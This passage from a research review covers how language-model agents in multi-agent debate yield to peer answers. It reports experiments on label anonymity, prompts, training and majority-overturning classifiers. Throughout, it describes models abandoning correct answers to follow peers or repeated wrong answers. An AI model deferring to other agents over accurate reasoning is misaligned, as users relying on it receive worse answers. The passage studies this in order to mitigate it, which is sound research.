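| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.3% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 54.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 40.4% | 48.6% | 40.8% | 47.5% |
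| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.9% | 27.4% | 49.8% | 47.1% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 80.0% | 19.2% | 51.2% | 48.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 61.8% | 38.2% | 50.9% | 47.3% |

Each peer was a copy of the same model, so its answer was as reliable as the agent's own. Yet when Qwen2.5-32B could see the labels, it chose the peer's answer four times as often as its own, a preference that reliability can't justify. Across the five models and four question sets, the labels shifted agents toward the peer in 18 of 20 combinations.

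The nearly even split without labels does not show that agents were weighing the reasons, because an agent that can't tell its own answer from a copy's will choose each about equally often on average, even if it picks at random. The relevant measure is whether it picks the correct one. For Qwen2.5-32B on the medical questions, anonymity reduced harmful revisions by 64% and beneficial ones by only 15%, relative to their earlier rates. If nearly all the disagreements were between the correct answer and a wrong one, harmful revisions fell from roughly 68% to 24% and beneficial ones from roughly 92% to 78%. Harmful revisions also fell by a larger proportion than beneficial ones in most other combinations.

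This is a good result if the goal is to lower h while preserving b, but accuracy on the full question sets hardly changed. One likely reason is that agents often agree from the start, in which case the labels matter little. Choi and colleagues also expected no systematic gain. Removing labels adds no evidence about which answer is right, so their earlier proof about debate still applies.

Anonymity could hurt a group when one peer really knows more. In a test with assigned roles, agents followed a peer playing a doctor 52% of the time with labels and 35% without. For a peer playing a general assistant, the rates were 64% with labels and 43% without. But both roles ran on Qwen2.5-7B and scored about 80% by themselves, so the group had no real expert. Anonymity also leaves the number of peers visible, so an agent that sees four identical answers can still be swayed by their number.

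### Prompts for independence and reflection

Weng and colleagues tried two prompts on Llama3-70B and Qwen2-72B in BenchForm, where six peers unanimously give a right or wrong answer. One prompt described the model as an independent thinker instead of the usual helpful assistant. They measured the independence rate, the share of initially correct answers that stayed correct under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. With this prompt, it rose from 28.6% to 40.0% for Llama and from 57.6% to 68.6% for Qwen.

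The conformity rate also fell under Correct Guidance, where it measures how often a model corrects its own wrong answer after six peers give the right one. The persona therefore made both models less responsive to peers in general, without making them better at telling good answers from bad ones.

The other prompt asked the model to double-check its answer. Llama's errors fell from 44.4% to 22.8% under Trust and from 69.9% to 35.2% under Doubt. The original prompt had asked for only an answer, so much of this improvement may come from the chance to reason. Qwen, by contrast, became more likely to follow peers who had been right before but were now wrong, and its errors under Trust rose from 30.5% to 45.0%. It also corrected fewer of its own mistakes under Correct Guidance.

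### Training with peers in the prompt

Training could in principle teach a model when to believe its peers. In *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure*, Song, Pala and colleagues (2025) compared training with prompting on KAIROS, a simulated quiz of 3,000 questions. The model sees four earlier rounds, then a new question with answers from three to six peers. Each peer either supports or opposes the answer the model gave alone. When that answer was wrong, an opposing peer sometimes gives the correct one.

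The researchers also varied how often the peers had agreed with the model in earlier rounds. They call this trust, but a peer that agrees with a mistaken model is also mistaken. Qwen2.5-14B changed its answer more often when the peers had always agreed with it than when they never had, and harmful revisions increased more than beneficial ones. It kept its correct answer against a plausible wrong one 54% of the time, down from 67.5%, and accepted a peer's correct answer 72.5% of the time, up from 67.1%.

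Song and colleagues tested three Qwen2.5 models (3, 7 and 14 billion parameters), Llama-3.2-3B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained the models on 10,000 questions from other datasets. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learned to reproduce the correct answer to a question that came with peers' responses. In reinforcement learning, it tried each question several times, and training made the attempts that ended in the correct answer more likely. The table gives average accuracy for the five models. Its reinforcement learning results are for the most accurate version, which also included peers in the training prompts.

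| Training | Alone | With peers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9% | 51.3% | −4.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.3% | 44.2% | −9.1 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 65.6% | 60.7% | −4.9 points |

Reinforcement learning improved accuracy by more than nine points, but peers still lowered it by about five. Most of the gain therefore came from answering questions better rather than handling peers better. Supervised fine-tuning increased harmful revisions by about 16 points and beneficial ones by about 7. After reinforcement learning, harmful revisions were within a point of their original rate and beneficial ones were more common. Song and colleagues never had the models answer again without peers, so some of the beneficial revisions may have come from the second attempt alone.

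Including peers in the training prompts helped. On a set of hard reasoning questions, a Qwen2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning without peers scored 84% alone and 65% with peers. The version trained with peers scored 77% alone and 74% with peers.

Prompts had less effect. With peers present, average accuracy was 52.4% with a persona that encouraged independence, 48.2% with a request to reflect, and 51.3% with neither. The persona raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on mathematics questions from 32% to 63% when the model worked alone. With peers, the model scored 34% with the persona and 37% without it. An instruction that improves a model's own reasoning may therefore not help once the prompt includes peers' answers.

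The 2025 paper concludes that the best training made models less robust, meaning that peers changed the models' accuracy more, although the averages in the table show little difference. The revised version, *Measuring and Mitigating Rapport Bias of Large Language Models* (Song, 2026), reports that carefully configured reinforcement learning improved both robustness and accuracy for some models.

### Overturning a majority

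Another approach leaves the agents' behaviour alone and changes how the group counts their votes. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions independently and then debate for two rounds. The vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of them. Majority voting was correct on 74.3% of all questions. A rule that sided with the dissenter whenever the dissenter was right, and only then, would have raised this to 84.3%.

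He and colleagues attribute these lost answers to errors that the models share, but independent errors could also produce many of them. When three independent agents are equally accurate on a question with two options, the dissenter in a split is right as often as a single agent is wrong. On WinoGrande, which has two options, the dissenter was right in 14% of splits, as expected from independent agents that are 86% accurate. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the dissenter was right in 47% of splits. Independent agents would rarely agree on the same wrong option out of five, so shared errors or the debate itself are more likely causes there.

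To decide when to overturn a vote, He and colleagues trained a classifier built from decision trees on 22 features of the debate. Ten describe the agents' behaviour, such as whether the dissenter held its position or introduced new information, and how often agents endorsed each side. Four describe the votes. The other eight are ratings by GPT-4o, which judged the reasoning on both sides without seeing the answer key. The classifier overturned a vote only when it estimated that the dissenter was likely enough to be right.

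| Rule for split votes | Correct reversals | Wrong reversals | Net change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, all 22 features | 39 | 9 | +1.7 points |
| Classifier, behaviour only | 31 | 9 | +1.3 points |
| Classifier, GPT-4o's ratings only | 17 | 7 | +0.6 points |
| GPT-4o reads the debate and decides | 70 | 94 | −1.4 points |

The full classifier recovered 22% of the lost answers and made few mistakes, but the agents' behaviour alone accounts for most of its gain, and its three most important features measure how much endorsement each side received. It therefore relied more on how the agents argued than on whether their reasons were sound. Reasons may count for more where their quality is easy to see. On school mathematics, where a dissenter can point to a specific calculation error, the classifier made 11 correct reversals and no wrong ones.

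The gain of 1.7 points is probably too high, because He and colleagues chose a separate probability threshold for each dataset using the same labelled answers on which they reported the results. The best single threshold for all six datasets gained 1.1 points. GPT-4o was also at a disadvantage in the comparison, because as a judge it had no labelled examples to learn from and no threshold to keep it from intervening too often. Still, its 94 wrong reversals show that letting another language model overrule a vote is risky.

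### Three conditions for using several agents

The best-tested precaution is to collect independent answers before agents see one another's. In Choi and colleagues' earlier experiments, a vote on first answers beat debate on average for both Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. On Hao and colleagues' full set of questions, a single GPT-4o agent was right 75.1% of the time using 700 tokens per question, and a vote of five was right 76.2% of the time using 3,500. Debate with reasons added about one more percentage point, but reconsidering without peers added just as much with fewer tokens. Agents in all these experiments answered alone first, so the results don't show how much worse a group does if its members see their peers' answers before forming their own.

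Hao and colleagues also recommend checking answers with an outside verifier, but they did not test one. The verifier could be a set of tests for a program or a proof checker for a proof. It would provide information about whether the new answer is correct, which their predictor did not. In their debates, some agents kept their answer when they reconsidered without peers but changed it after seeing their peers' stances. Of these, 349 corrected a wrong answer and 295 gave up a correct one, for a net gain of 54 correct answers. If a verifier had approved 80% of the correct new answers and 20% of the wrong ones, and agents had otherwise kept their old answers, they would have made 279 corrections and lost 59 correct answers, for a net gain of 220.

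This calculation assumes that the verifier's errors are unrelated to the agents' errors. That may not hold if the verifier is another language model, since it could accept the same wrong argument. Many questions, such as those about policy or taste, have no verifier.

Finally, a group should not treat agents that share a model or a source as independent, because in measurements of correlated errors, panels of nine or more models were worth only about two to four independent votes. None of the remedy experiments tested a rule that discounts such agents. A system could apply one by grouping answers by model and source, then giving each additional answer from the same group less weight. Some discount would still be needed for models from different companies, because their errors also overlap.
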